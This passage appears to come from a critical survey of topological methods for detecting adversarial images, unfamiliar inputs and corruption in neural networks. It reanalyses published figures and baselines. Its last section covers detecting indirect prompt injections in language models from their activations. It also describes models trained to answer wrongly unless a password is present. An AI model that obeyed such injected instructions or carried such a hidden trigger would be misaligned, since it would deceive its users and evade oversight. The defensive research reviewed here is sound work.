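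- Average matching. Average the match over all ten digits, and raise an alarm if it is more than one standard deviation above the mean for normal images.
- Average edge weight. Compare the mean weight of the subgraph's edges with its usual range.
- Edge count. Raise an alarm if the subgraph has more edges than a limit computed from normal images.

They made the adversarial images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that produces a chosen wrong answer. From each of 50 digits they made nine adversarial images, one for every wrong digit, and tested these 450 against 450 normal images. In a second set of 450 attacks, they aimed for high confidence in the wrong answer and altered the images about twice as much. The table gives the accuracy of each rule, where guessing would score 0.5.

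| Rule | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | High-confidence attacks, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest class | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.925 |
| Average matching | 0.885 | 0.478 | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.938 |
| Average edge weight | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.857 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Edge count | 0.969 | 0.816 | 0.786 | not reported | 0.984 |

Counting edges with $\lambda=0.1$ gave the best results. It missed 10 of the 450 low-confidence attacks, with 18 false alarms, and none of the high-confidence attacks, with 14 false alarms.

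These results depend on the threshold $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ moves from 0.1 to 0.05, average matching falls from 0.885 to 0.478 and flags 52 normal images but only 32 attacked ones, while the closest-class rule improves. Edge counting also needs $\lambda$ to be close to 0.1. Above that value, the subgraphs of normal images have no edges left, and below it, the subgraphs of normal and attacked images start to look alike. Gebhart and Schrater tried every threshold on the same images, so 0.969 is the best of several attempts and not the accuracy of a detector fixed in advance. It is some reassurance that $\lambda=0.1$ also works on the second set of attacks, although they changed the edge limit for that set.

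One possible reason for the fragility is that lifetimes grow with the signals, so a fixed threshold lets more components through when activations are large. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a change in the pattern of connections. It also has no confidence baseline, and 450 attacks on 50 digits are less informative than attacks on 450 different digits would be. (There is a puzzle in the edge-weight rule as well. Gebhart and Schrater report lower average weights for adversarial images, but their printed formula flags higher ones, so one of the two must have the direction wrong.)

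### Recovering the original class

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, moved from detecting attacks to explaining them. They trained two four-layer designs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, and a variant of AlexNet, a larger image classifier, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared subgraphs edge by edge instead of by counts, weighting each edge by its signal and by the lifetime of its component. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can work from such comparisons, to predict an image's class from its subgraph.

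On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, this second classifier was right for 80% to 89% of normal images. It also recovered the true class for 70% to 83% of adversarial images, all of which the network itself got wrong. Much of the original image's structure evidently survives inside the network even when the output is wrong.

This suggests detecting attacks by raising an alarm whenever the two classifiers disagree, though Gebhart and colleagues did not report such a detector. For the MNIST network with ReLU units, it would catch at least the 70.3% of attacks for which the subgraph classifier identifies the true class. But the network classifies 97.6% of normal images correctly, and the subgraph classifier 89.3%. If both figures hold for the same images, the detector would have a high false-alarm rate, between 8% and 13% of normal inputs.

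As a control, Gebhart and colleagues added random noise of the same size as the adversarial alteration to each image, and found that the two changed the subgraph differently. The effect on the subgraph therefore depends on the direction of the alteration as well as its size. Between 80% and 100% of the adversarial images, depending on the network, produced more edges than their originals. A monitor could not use that comparison directly, because it would not have the original image. The added edges also did not resemble the usual subgraph of the class the attacker was aiming for, which is evidence against the idea that an attack works by activating the target class's own features.

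Ballester and colleagues report that Muller and colleagues later used the same graphs in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act from rewards. Muller's group tracked the Betti numbers of the activation graph from moment to moment. This is closer to a live monitor, but the group used it for analysis.

### Looking only at poorly trained edges

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, object that the whole-network method takes too much computation on larger networks and does not explain the differences it finds. Their starting point is that a trained network can usually lose most of its weights without losing accuracy. Normal inputs therefore presumably rely on a small set of important connections, and attacks may work through the rest.

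To find the rest, they compare each weight with its value before training and keep the fraction $q$ of edges whose absolute size grew least. This choice doesn't depend on the input, so every image's graph has the same edges. They compute the H0 diagram of each graph, and a support vector machine uses the distances between diagrams to separate normal from adversarial images. Computation time grows in proportion to $q$, and the method detects attacks well even when $q$ is small. It needs the weights from before training, which someone who has downloaded a trained model often doesn't have.

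Goibert and colleagues ran the broadest experiments of the adversarial studies here. They tested small LeNet-type networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs). Two of the three attacks use the network's gradients, and the third uses only its decisions. They compared their topological detector with two established ones. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the class averages, allowing for the spread in each direction. The other estimates the local dimension of the data around the input. The topological detector had a higher AUROC than both for every attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and the three were about equal on CIFAR-10.

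They also trained a support vector machine on the raw edge weights, without computing homology. It performed about as well as the established detectors on the small networks but worse on the ResNets. This is fairly good evidence that the diagram helps, but the reason may not be topology. A diagram also discards the positions of the edges and is much shorter than the raw weights, which makes it easier to learn from. A sorted list of the same weights would have been a closer control.

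### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues wanted a score that needs no examples of attacks and works on a network someone else has trained. Their two-stage procedure builds a separate activation graph for each pair of neighbouring layers. All units are present from the start, so each H0 diagram is the sorted list of edge weights in the graph's maximum spanning tree.

1. Run the training data through the network. For each layer $\ell$ and each predicted class $k$, average the sorted lists position by position to get a reference list $\overline{D}_{\ell,k}$.
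2. For a new input $x$, find the predicted class $k(x)$, compute the list $D_\ell(x)$ for each layer, and average its distance to the reference over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{TU}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{Dist}\big(D_\ell(x),\overline{D}_{\ell,k(x)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Dist}(w,w')=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-w'_i)^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of edges in the tree, one less than the number of units in the two layers.

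The toy layer above has signals 3, 2, 1 and 0.2. The first three connect all four units, and the last would close a loop, so the list is {3, 2, 1}. Suppose the reference for the predicted class is {2.5, 2, 0.9}. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.1, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.26/3}\approx0.29$. Doubling both inputs turns the list into {6, 4, 2} and raises the distance to 2.41, although the pattern of connections is the same. Halving the original inputs gives {1.5, 1, 0.5} and a distance of 0.85. So the score responds to signals that are too strong or too weak, and it may not respond to anything else.

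The method takes little computation. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs has 401,408 edges, and its tree reduces them to 1,295 numbers. Lacombe and colleagues extracted the tree in about 0.03 seconds on a laptop processor, though loading the matrix into their software took up to 0.9 seconds. One can also skip layers, as they did by using only the last two in their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks.

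### Results on unfamiliar inputs

The main test is whether the score separates a network's training data from other data. Two of the networks classify molecules from the MUTAG and COX2 data sets, which represent them as graphs of atoms and bonds, and a third classifies CIFAR-10 images. The "fake" sets contain random graphs. The baseline treats low confidence in the network's output as a sign of an anomaly. The AUROCs are in percent, and the last column gives the baseline's AUROC if high confidence were treated as the sign of an anomaly instead.

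| Training data | Anomalies | Topological uncertainty | Confidence | Confidence, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | fake MUTAG | 99.8 | 1.7 | 98.3 |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 100.0 | 31 | 69 |
| COX2 | fake COX2 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 98.6 |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 100.0 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 94.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 88.2 | 27.2 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
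| CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | 80.2 | 31.8 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 65.8 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | textures | 57.3 | 32.6 | 67.4 |

The molecule results are nearly perfect, but the task looks very easy. The networks receive 40 numbers per molecule, 30 of them eigenvalues of a matrix describing the molecule's graph. There is one eigenvalue per atom, and zeros fill the remaining places if the molecule has fewer than 30 atoms. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and so about 12 zeros, while an average COX2 molecule has 41 atoms and no padding. Counting zeros would probably be enough to tell most MUTAG molecules from COX2 molecules.

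The fake molecules may be even easier to detect. Lacombe and colleagues say that these have as many edges as the real ones on average, but their published formula joins each pair of $n$ vertices with probability $m/n^2$, where $m$ is the desired number of edges. There are only about $n^2/2$ pairs, so if the code follows the formula, the fakes have about half as many edges as intended, and about a third of the vertices in a typical fake MUTAG molecule have no edges.

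On images, the score works best when the anomalies look least like photographs, such as MNIST digits, which are mostly black, and noise images, which contain no objects. House numbers and textures are real photographs, and on these the AUROC drops to 65.8 and 57.3. The false positive rates at a 95% true positive rate are 83.6% and 90.3%, which makes the score nearly useless as an alarm. In a separate test with a network trained on MNIST and anomalies from Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was 98.

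The normal scores and the reference lists in these comparisons both come from the training data. New inputs from the same source could score somewhat higher, so the AUROCs may be slightly inflated.

### The weak baseline

In eight of the ten rows the confidence baseline does worse than chance, and in three it ranks almost every case backwards, because these networks are systematically more confident on anomalies than on their own training data. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge this for the molecules and call it surprising. The comparison therefore shows that topological uncertainty beats confidence on networks where confidence has failed, but it is much weaker evidence about networks where confidence works.

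Reversing the sign of the baseline's confidence score would have beaten topological uncertainty on SVHN and on textures, but made the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows worse. It also wouldn't be a fair detector, because nobody knows in advance which sign to use. The original comparison isn't quite fair either, because topological uncertainty measures distance from the usual value in both directions, whereas the baseline counts only unusually low confidence. A closer match would measure how far the confidence, or the largest output before softmax, is from its average for the predicted class.

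Larger activations could explain both results, since they tend to raise softmax confidence and can also raise topological uncertainty. Lacombe and colleagues did not measure the size of the activations, so this is a guess.

Some of the baseline figures also contradict each other. If a detector has a false positive rate of $f$ when its true positive rate is 95%, its AUROC is at least $0.95(1-f)$. For the MNIST network tested on Fashion-MNIST, Lacombe and colleagues give the confidence baseline a false positive rate of 0%, which implies an AUROC of at least 95%, but they report 64%. In the two COX2 rows, a false positive rate of 91.2% implies an AUROC of at least 8.4%, but they report 1.4% and 1.1%. The figures for topological uncertainty all satisfy the bound. The baseline figures therefore probably contain an error, so the size of the gap between the two methods is not very reliable.

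### Corrupted digits and the choice of a model

Lacombe and colleagues also tested gradual damage by inverting between 0 and 500 of the 784 pixels in each of 1,000 MNIST test images. As the damage grew, accuracy fell and topological uncertainty rose, while confidence stayed close to 100%. This is the paper's best argument for looking inside the network, because confidence alone would not have revealed the large loss of accuracy. But inverting pixels in a mostly black image also makes it much brighter, and the toy layer shows that stronger signals alone can raise the score. Gaussian blur, which leaves overall brightness roughly unchanged, also raised topological uncertainty, but confidence fell too and could have been used to detect the problem. Lacombe and colleagues report averages and ranges over the batch, and they suggest using the scores the same way, by checking their distribution in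 each day's data.

The model-selection test also uses averages. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks on MNIST, each to tell one pair of digits apart. They then ranked the networks by their average topological uncertainty on 200 images of two digits, without using the digits' identities. The five networks with the lowest scores were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest, and the gap was 12.6 points in the same test on Fashion-MNIST. Ranking by confidence gave gaps of 6.6 and 4.7 points. Lacombe and colleagues point out that a perfectly reliable score would give a gap of about 50 points, so low uncertainty is only a modest guide to a suitable model.

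### A re-run with a stronger baseline

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) independently tests topological uncertainty but does not replicate the original method exactly. It measures each image's distance to the reference lists of all ten classes, not just the predicted class, and tests whether a set of corrupted images differs from a set of clean ones. The networks are fully connected, with two or four layers. The baseline applies the same statistical test to the softmax outputs. With 200 images in each set, the two methods detected the corruption in the following percentages of cases (topological uncertainty first, softmax second).

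| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 15.9 / 18.8 | 12.6 / 16.3 | 19.4 / 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.9 / 27.7 | 26.7 / 56.8 | 50.6 / 79.2 |
| Pixels turned black | 71.1 / 48.2 | 56.6 / 46.9 | 75.6 / 78.9 |
| Uniform noise | 16.8 / 8.4 | 16.1 / 41.1 | 31.9 / 61.5 |

Softmax does better in seven of the twelve comparisons. This must be partly because this test detects a change in either direction, so an overconfident network no longer ruins the baseline. Topological uncertainty is still clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, except on blur, but does much worse than softmax on noise in the two simpler data sets.

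The re-run also suggests that the score measures more than signal strength. One variant first standardises each layer of the activation graph by subtracting the mean of its edges and dividing by their standard deviation, so that doubling all the signals in a layer has no effect. This should have destroyed the detection if the score measured only overall signal strength. On MNIST, with sets of 100 images, it instead raised the detection of Gaussian noise from 37% to 75% and of uniform noise from 21% to 58%, while the detection of blackened pixels fell from 62% to 58%. At least for noise, overall signal strength seems to have been obscuring more useful information.

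### Newer versions

Two studies from 2025 extend topological uncertainty, both with small fully connected networks. *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference* (Fukushima and Kamata, 2025) applies it in astrophysics. The networks take the masses and radii of 20 neutron stars and estimate how pressure depends on density inside them. The outputs are continuous, so there are no predicted classes from which to build the reference lists. Fukushima and Kamata instead use simulated stars, for which they know the right answer, and sort the network's estimates into successes and failures. They average the spanning-tree lists in each group, then assign a new estimate to the group whose average is closer to its own list.

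They tested this on 500 successes and 500 failures. In the best case the method classified more than 90% correctly, but the result depended on the network's design in ways they could not explain. For one network with four hidden layers, the method recognised successes well but recognised failures less well than it did for a much smaller network. The method also needs labelled failures, so it can find errors like those in its labelled examples, but there is no reason to expect it to detect new kinds. They did not compare it with a plain classifier trained on the same labels, which would have been the natural comparison.

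Yeh and Yang remove the reference lists altogether. Their networks are Bayesian, which means that training produces a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ instead of a single set. They draw 30 sets of weights, compute an input's diagrams with each, and take the variance as the score:

$$\mathrm{pTU}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[D_\ell(x,F_\theta)\big],$$

where $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. A high value means that plausible versions of the network respond to the input in different ways. Signal strength matters here too, since doubling an input doubles every bar in the first layer and therefore quadruples the variance there. The score also costs 30 passes through the network per input. Yeh and Yang used it only to compare whole sets of images and report p-values, so their experiments do not show how well it ranks single inputs.

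## Experiments that compare batches of inputs in image classifiers

Studies that treat one layer's activation vectors as points usually compare batches of images, because a single image gives only one point, which has no shape. Most start from the hypothesis of topological simplification, that a trained classifier maps each class to a single cluster without loops. If a network can do this only for data like its training data, unfamiliar images should form a more complicated point cloud.

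### Topological simplification

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, based the hypothesis mainly on three artificial data sets whose shape they knew in advance. In the first, one class fills nine small disks inside a larger disk, and the other class fills the rest of the larger disk, so the second class has nine holes. The second data set consists of nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the third of nine groups, each with a ball inside a sphere inside a larger sphere. They trained fully connected networks of four to ten layers until the networks made no errors on the training data and had an error rate of about 0.01% on new data. They trained at least 30 networks of each design.

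They measured the distance between two points by linking each point to its nearest neighbours (14 for the disks) and counting the links on the shortest path, rather than using Euclidean distance directly. Doubling all the activations therefore doesn't change the distances. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale on the input data, where they could check the numbers of components and holes, and kept both settings fixed for every layer. These numbers then fell through the layers, nearly always to one component and no holes. They fell fastest in networks with ReLU units and slowest with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, which occasionally raised them.

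The large drop in Betti numbers with tanh is surprising. Tanh is continuous and invertible, and so is almost any weight matrix between layers of equal width, so in exact arithmetic these layers can't merge two clusters or close a hole. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the drop to rounding errors. A simpler possibility is that two clusters stay separate but move so close together that points in one are among the nearest neighbours of points in the other. The measured number of clusters would then fall even though the topology hadn't changed.

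For a test on real images, they reduced each MNIST digit to 50 numbers and trained networks with ten layers, mostly of ten units, to tell one digit from the rest. The table gives the total number of components, loops and cavities for the digit 0.

| Units | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
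| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU network ends with a single component at every scale, as the hypothesis predicts, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the scale. At 1.5 the simplification is very large. At 3.5 there is nothing to simplify, and the tanh network makes the data's topology more complicated. Naitzat and colleagues could pick a scale that gave the correct topology for the disks, but the correct topology for handwritten zeros is unknown.

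### Counting loops and measuring their size

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, ran a similar disk experiment with 100 ReLU networks of 11 layers and described their result as contradicting the earlier finding. They looked at loops in the class with nine holes, after rescaling every layer so that the largest distance was 1. They measured complexity by the norm of the persistence landscape, which covers all scales at once. This norm didn't fall steadily through the layers, and it tended to rise during training.

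The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the number of loops and the norm of the persistence landscape can move in opposite directions. In a landscape, each bar becomes a triangle half as high as the bar is long, so a loop with lifetime $\ell$ adds $\ell^3/12$ to the squared norm. Nine loops with lifetime 0.1 add 0.00075 in total, and one loop with lifetime 0.3 adds 0.00225. A layer that replaced the nine small loops with the large one would have eight fewer loops but raise the norm by a factor of 1.7.

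Wheeler and colleagues' MNIST experiment doesn't really test simplification within a class. It used 2,000 images of all ten digits and a variant called local homology, which treats the half of the points farthest from the centre as a single point. They observed that the images of each class tend to lie along a line out from the centre. Ten such lines, joined at the centre and again at their outer ends, form nine loops. A network that separates the digits well will therefore count as complex, even if each digit forms one simple cluster.

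*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on networks that can also run backwards to reconstruct an input. On the disk data, these networks lost their separate components too, but on average 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same design. Smaller networks lost them earlier. A monitor that reads one fixed layer could therefore measure quite different amounts of simplification in two equally accurate networks. The study can't settle the dispute about steady decline, because its measure of timing ignores any layer in which the count goes up. On MNIST, Shaw and colleagues again had to choose the scale by inspection, and they focused on 0.2 and 0.3 because smaller values left the points in fragments and larger ones soon connected everything.

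### Convolutional networks

All these networks are tiny by the standards of image recognition. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Such networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, so each layer gives one activation vector per position. The researchers computed barcodes using only the longest vector from each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then measured the distances between the layers' persistence diagrams.

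Across 100 of these networks trained from different random starting weights, the pattern of distances between layers hardly changed (the average correlation was about 0.91). This is encouraging for monitoring, since retraining a model need not completely change the shape of its activations. But an alarm threshold set for one network might not work for a retrained one, because two patterns can correlate well even when all the distances in one are larger.

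In a second test, Purvine and colleagues removed more and more of the principal components from a layer's activations and checked when the diagram moved farther than it does between two networks with different starting weights. That point depended heavily on the layer. They concluded that the distance fails this test of sensitivity, so substantial damage to a representation can go undetected.

They also drew Mapper graphs from 50,000 training images, using the length of each activation vector to arrange the points. In the last convolutional layer, short vectors from different classes mixed in the middle of the graph, and longer ones formed branches that mostly held one class each. Earlier layers separated the classes less clearly, which fits the idea that the network separates classes in its later layers, although a branch in a Mapper graph is not the same as a single cluster in a barcode.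 The branches stayed intact when the images had slight noise but blurred with stronger noise.

### Longer bars for unfamiliar images

Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) applied the hypothesis to anomalies in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*. They reason that if familiar data become simple, a point cloud that stays complicated must come from unfamiliar data. This inference is valid, but detection also requires unfamiliar data to stay complicated, which the hypothesis does not imply. A classifier with ten classes has to assign every image to one of them, and it might squeeze unfamiliar images into the same tight clusters as normal ones.

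To find out, they trained one ResNet18 on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and from CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 other categories. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, which gives 512 numbers per image, and repeated the following steps 50,000 times for each data set:

1. Draw 150 images at random, with replacement.
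2. Compute the H0 and H1 barcodes of their activation vectors.
3. Record the mean and maximum lifetimes.

The table shows the 95% intervals for the mean H0 lifetime of a batch.

| Network | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000–1.118 | 0.996–1.113 | 1.303–1.460 (EMNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.452–1.586 | 1.529–1.719 | 2.272–2.460 (CIFAR-100) |

The intervals for test images and unfamiliar images are far apart. Measured at the interval midpoints, the bars are 31% longer for EMNIST than for MNIST, and 46% longer for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. A threshold of 1.2 for the first network and 2.0 for the second would sort nearly all of these batches correctly.

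However, the threshold would have to be set on images not used in training, because on CIFAR-10 the test batches have longer bars than the training batches. If the batch means are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.586, the top of the training interval, would flag about 78% of ordinary test batches.

The other summaries were much less useful. The maximum H0 lifetimes overlapped, and so did the mean and maximum loop lifetimes. On MNIST, the maximum H0 lifetime was typically larger for training images than for EMNIST, which Datta and colleagues take as a sign of extreme outliers in the training data. Well-separated classes would have the same effect, because the longest finite H0 bar is the widest gap between two parts of the point cloud.

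The mean lifetime may also be a poor measure of topological simplification. A batch of 150 points has 149 finite H0 bars. If the points form ten tight clusters, nine of the bars reflect gaps between clusters and the other 140 reflect distances within them. The mean therefore depends mostly on how densely the points are packed and only slightly on the number of clusters. An overall difference in the scale of the activations would also change it.

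The number of classes in each batch is another possible explanation. A batch of 150 images has about 15 from each CIFAR-10 class but only one or two from each CIFAR-100 class. Even if a network had learned all 100 classes perfectly, images in the second batch would have fewer close neighbours, so the bars would be longer. Drawing the unfamiliar images from ten classes at a time would control for this, but Datta and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't say which version of EMNIST they used, which matters because some versions contain only letters and others include digits much like those in MNIST.

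In every comparison, all 150 images in the suspect batch were unfamiliar. Datta and colleagues did not build a detector, score single images or compare their measure with the network's confidence. They mention detection by subsampling only as a potential application, and add that mean and maximum lifetimes may not be the best statistics for it.

### Predictive topological uncertainty

Yeh and Yang's predictive topological uncertainty scores each image by the variance of its diagrams over draws of the network's random weights. Suppose two draws give one layer the bars {3, 2, 1} and {5, 2, 1}. Their average is {4, 2, 1}, and each list differs from the average by 1 in one of three places, so the variance is 1/3.

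Two sources of inputs with similar distributions provably have similar distributions of scores, but this result doesn't guarantee that a large change in the input distribution will noticeably change the scores.

A permutation test on the scores compares the two batches. Its statistic is the total difference between paired scores, after sorting each batch's scores and pairing them in order. The table gives the p-values, with rows for the data under test and columns for the network's training data.

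| Data under test | SVHN network | MNIST network | Fashion-MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test detects all nine unfamiliar data sets and raises no false alarms. But Yeh and Yang write that the SVHN network failed to detect CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the network's low accuracy of 70.4%. Their table gives a p-value of 0.026 for this case, so either the sentence or the number is wrong. The SVHN network is the weakest of the three in any case. Its results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are no longer significant if the threshold is divided by nine, to about 0.0056, to account for the nine comparisons.

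The p-value of 0.053 for Fashion-MNIST against itself only just avoids a false alarm. This is weak evidence of a problem, because when two sets come from the same source, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lowest of three will be 0.053 or less about 15% of the time. Three comparisons are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

The experiments were also small. The networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, and Yeh and Yang converted every image to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, which removed the photographs' colour and some of their detail. The results may not carry over to a network like ResNet18.

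In another experiment, Yeh and Yang measured how large a change must be for the test to detect it. They added random noise to Fashion-MNIST images, raised the noise's average in small steps, and ran the test 100 times at each step. The test rejected more often as the shift grew, and less often for networks trained with a little noise. A positive shift brightens the whole image, so the natural baseline would have been a test on average brightness, which needs no network.

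### From a batch to a single image

A batch can change for harmless reasons. If users of a digit classifier start sending mostly zeros, the activation vectors will probably crowd together and the bars will get shorter, even though every image is normal. If the traffic returns to all ten digits, the bars get longer again. A batch test can correctly report both changes even when there is no anomaly, so someone still has to look at the images to learn what happened.

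A negative result is also hard to interpret, because it may depend on how one summarises the barcode. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, tested batches of 200 text embeddings and found that total persistence detected 75% of one kind of attack at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the first function of the persistence landscape detected none.

The clear gaps that Datta and colleagues found between batches may correspond to only a modest difference between single images. Averaging over 150 images shrinks random variation by a factor of about 12, which makes a small shift easy to see. If the bars behaved roughly like independent measurements of single images and followed a bell curve, the published intervals would imply an AUROC of about 0.70 for EMNIST and 0.81 for CIFAR-100, even though the batches separate almost perfectly. Bars are not independent, so the true values could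 be higher or lower. Yeh and Yang had already computed a score for every image, so they could have reported an AUROC and made this kind of guesswork unnecessary.

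## Experiments that compare attacked and normal inputs in language models

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads for its user, such as an email or web page. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used persistent homology to compare prompts with and without such instructions in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They also trained two of the models to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password, and compared prompts with and without it. Both experiments mainly compared sets of inputs, as most of the image-classifier studies did.

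Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) assembled the injection prompts in *Get my drift?* to test a different detector. Each prompt contains a user's task and a retrieved text. The test prompts include 31,134 with clean text and 31,134 poisoned ones, whose text also contains a second task, such as a coding exercise or a harmful question. A fixed template surrounds every prompt and ends with "All requests that I am going to execute now are:".

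Fay and colleagues use the activation vector of the last token. This vector can draw on the whole prompt, and the template steers it towards the tasks the model has found there. Each prompt becomes one point per layer, typically in 4,096 dimensions. At each of five layers, usually 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32, they took these steps:

1. Draw 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 subsamples of 4,096 poisoned prompts.
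2. Compute the H0 and H1 barcodes of each subsample, using Euclidean distance.
3. Reduce each pair of barcodes to 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of five quantities: H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, total persistence and persistent entropy in each dimension.
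4. Discard any number whose correlation with one already kept exceeds 0.5. In Mistral 7B, this left between four and nine numbers, depending on the layer.
5. Train a logistic regression on 70% of the subsamples to tell clean from poisoned, and test it on the rest.

The largest model, Llama 3 70B, has 80 layers, so stopping at layer 32 leaves more than half of it unexamined.

### Topological compression

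The poisoned clouds had a higher mean H0 death in all six models, which means their points lay farther apart. They usually had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. The name is a little misleading because the cloud spreads out and only the variety of small features shrinks.

Some of the loop results are exceptions. At layer 32, poisoned prompts produced more loops than clean prompts in Phi-3 mini and shorter-lived loops in Mixtral. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others. The table gives the poisoned value minus the clean value for three of the models.

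| Model | Layer | Number of loops | Mean birth | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | −4 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | −155 | +0.24 | +0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | −166 | +14.74 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | −87 | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | −18 | +0.32 | +0.008 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | −192 | +18.34 | +0.59 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 | −4 | −0.0011 | +0.0002 |
| Phi-3 mini | 16 | −49 | +1.78 | +0.047 |
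| Phi-3 mini | 32 | +136 | +1.01 | +0.041 |

At layers 16 and 32, births shift 25 to 50 times as much as lifetimes. Enlarging the cloud uniformly would have this effect if the lifetimes of clean loops are about 2% to 4% of their birth scale. That seems plausible, because in a smaller test on Mistral the clean loops had a median birth of 69.4 and a median death of 71.6, which is 3% later. The later births and longer lifetimes may therefore both reflect a single change of scale. The missing loops are better evidence of a change in shape, because enlarging a cloud doesn't change its number of loops, but the number of loops is also the least consistent part of the pattern.

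That smaller test used attacks from a public red-teaming contest. The attacked cloud had fewer loops than the clean one (4 compared with 12), but its mean H0 death was also lower (51.7 compared with 55.4). Fay and colleagues attribute the lower mean to a few components that merged at very small scales, and note that the median rose. The attacked cloud also had fewer H0 bars (50 compared with 64), so it probably had fewer distinct points, which would tend to form fewer loops.

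Mean H0 death ranked first among the features that separate clean from poisoned subsamples in Mistral, partly because pruning kept it to represent a large block of correlated features that includes several loop statistics. Fay and colleagues say its high rank doesn't mean the loops are unimportant.

### Perfect scores for sets of prompts

The logistic regression classified every test subsample correctly, in all six models and at every layer examined. But each subsample is a set of 4,096 prompts that are either all clean or all poisoned. For comparison, Fay and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single prompts, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activation vectors from Mistral 7B. One was linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two classes relative to their spread. The table gives the accuracies.

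| Layer | Discriminant analysis, single prompts | Support vector machine, single prompts | Logistic regression, single prompts | Barcode numbers, sets of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The unrounded accuracies are all multiples of 1/400, so the test set for single prompts probably had 400 vectors and not the 600 that the stated 70/30 split would give.)

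Fay and colleagues conclude that the barcode numbers generally do better, especially in early layers, but classifying a set of prompts is much easier than classifying a single prompt. The least accurate linear classifier in their comparison, a logistic regression on vectors compressed to 128 numbers, was right 62% of the time. If it is right 62% of the time on each class, a majority vote over 4,096 prompts will practically never be wrong, because the expected vote is 16 standard errors away from a tie. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same sets.

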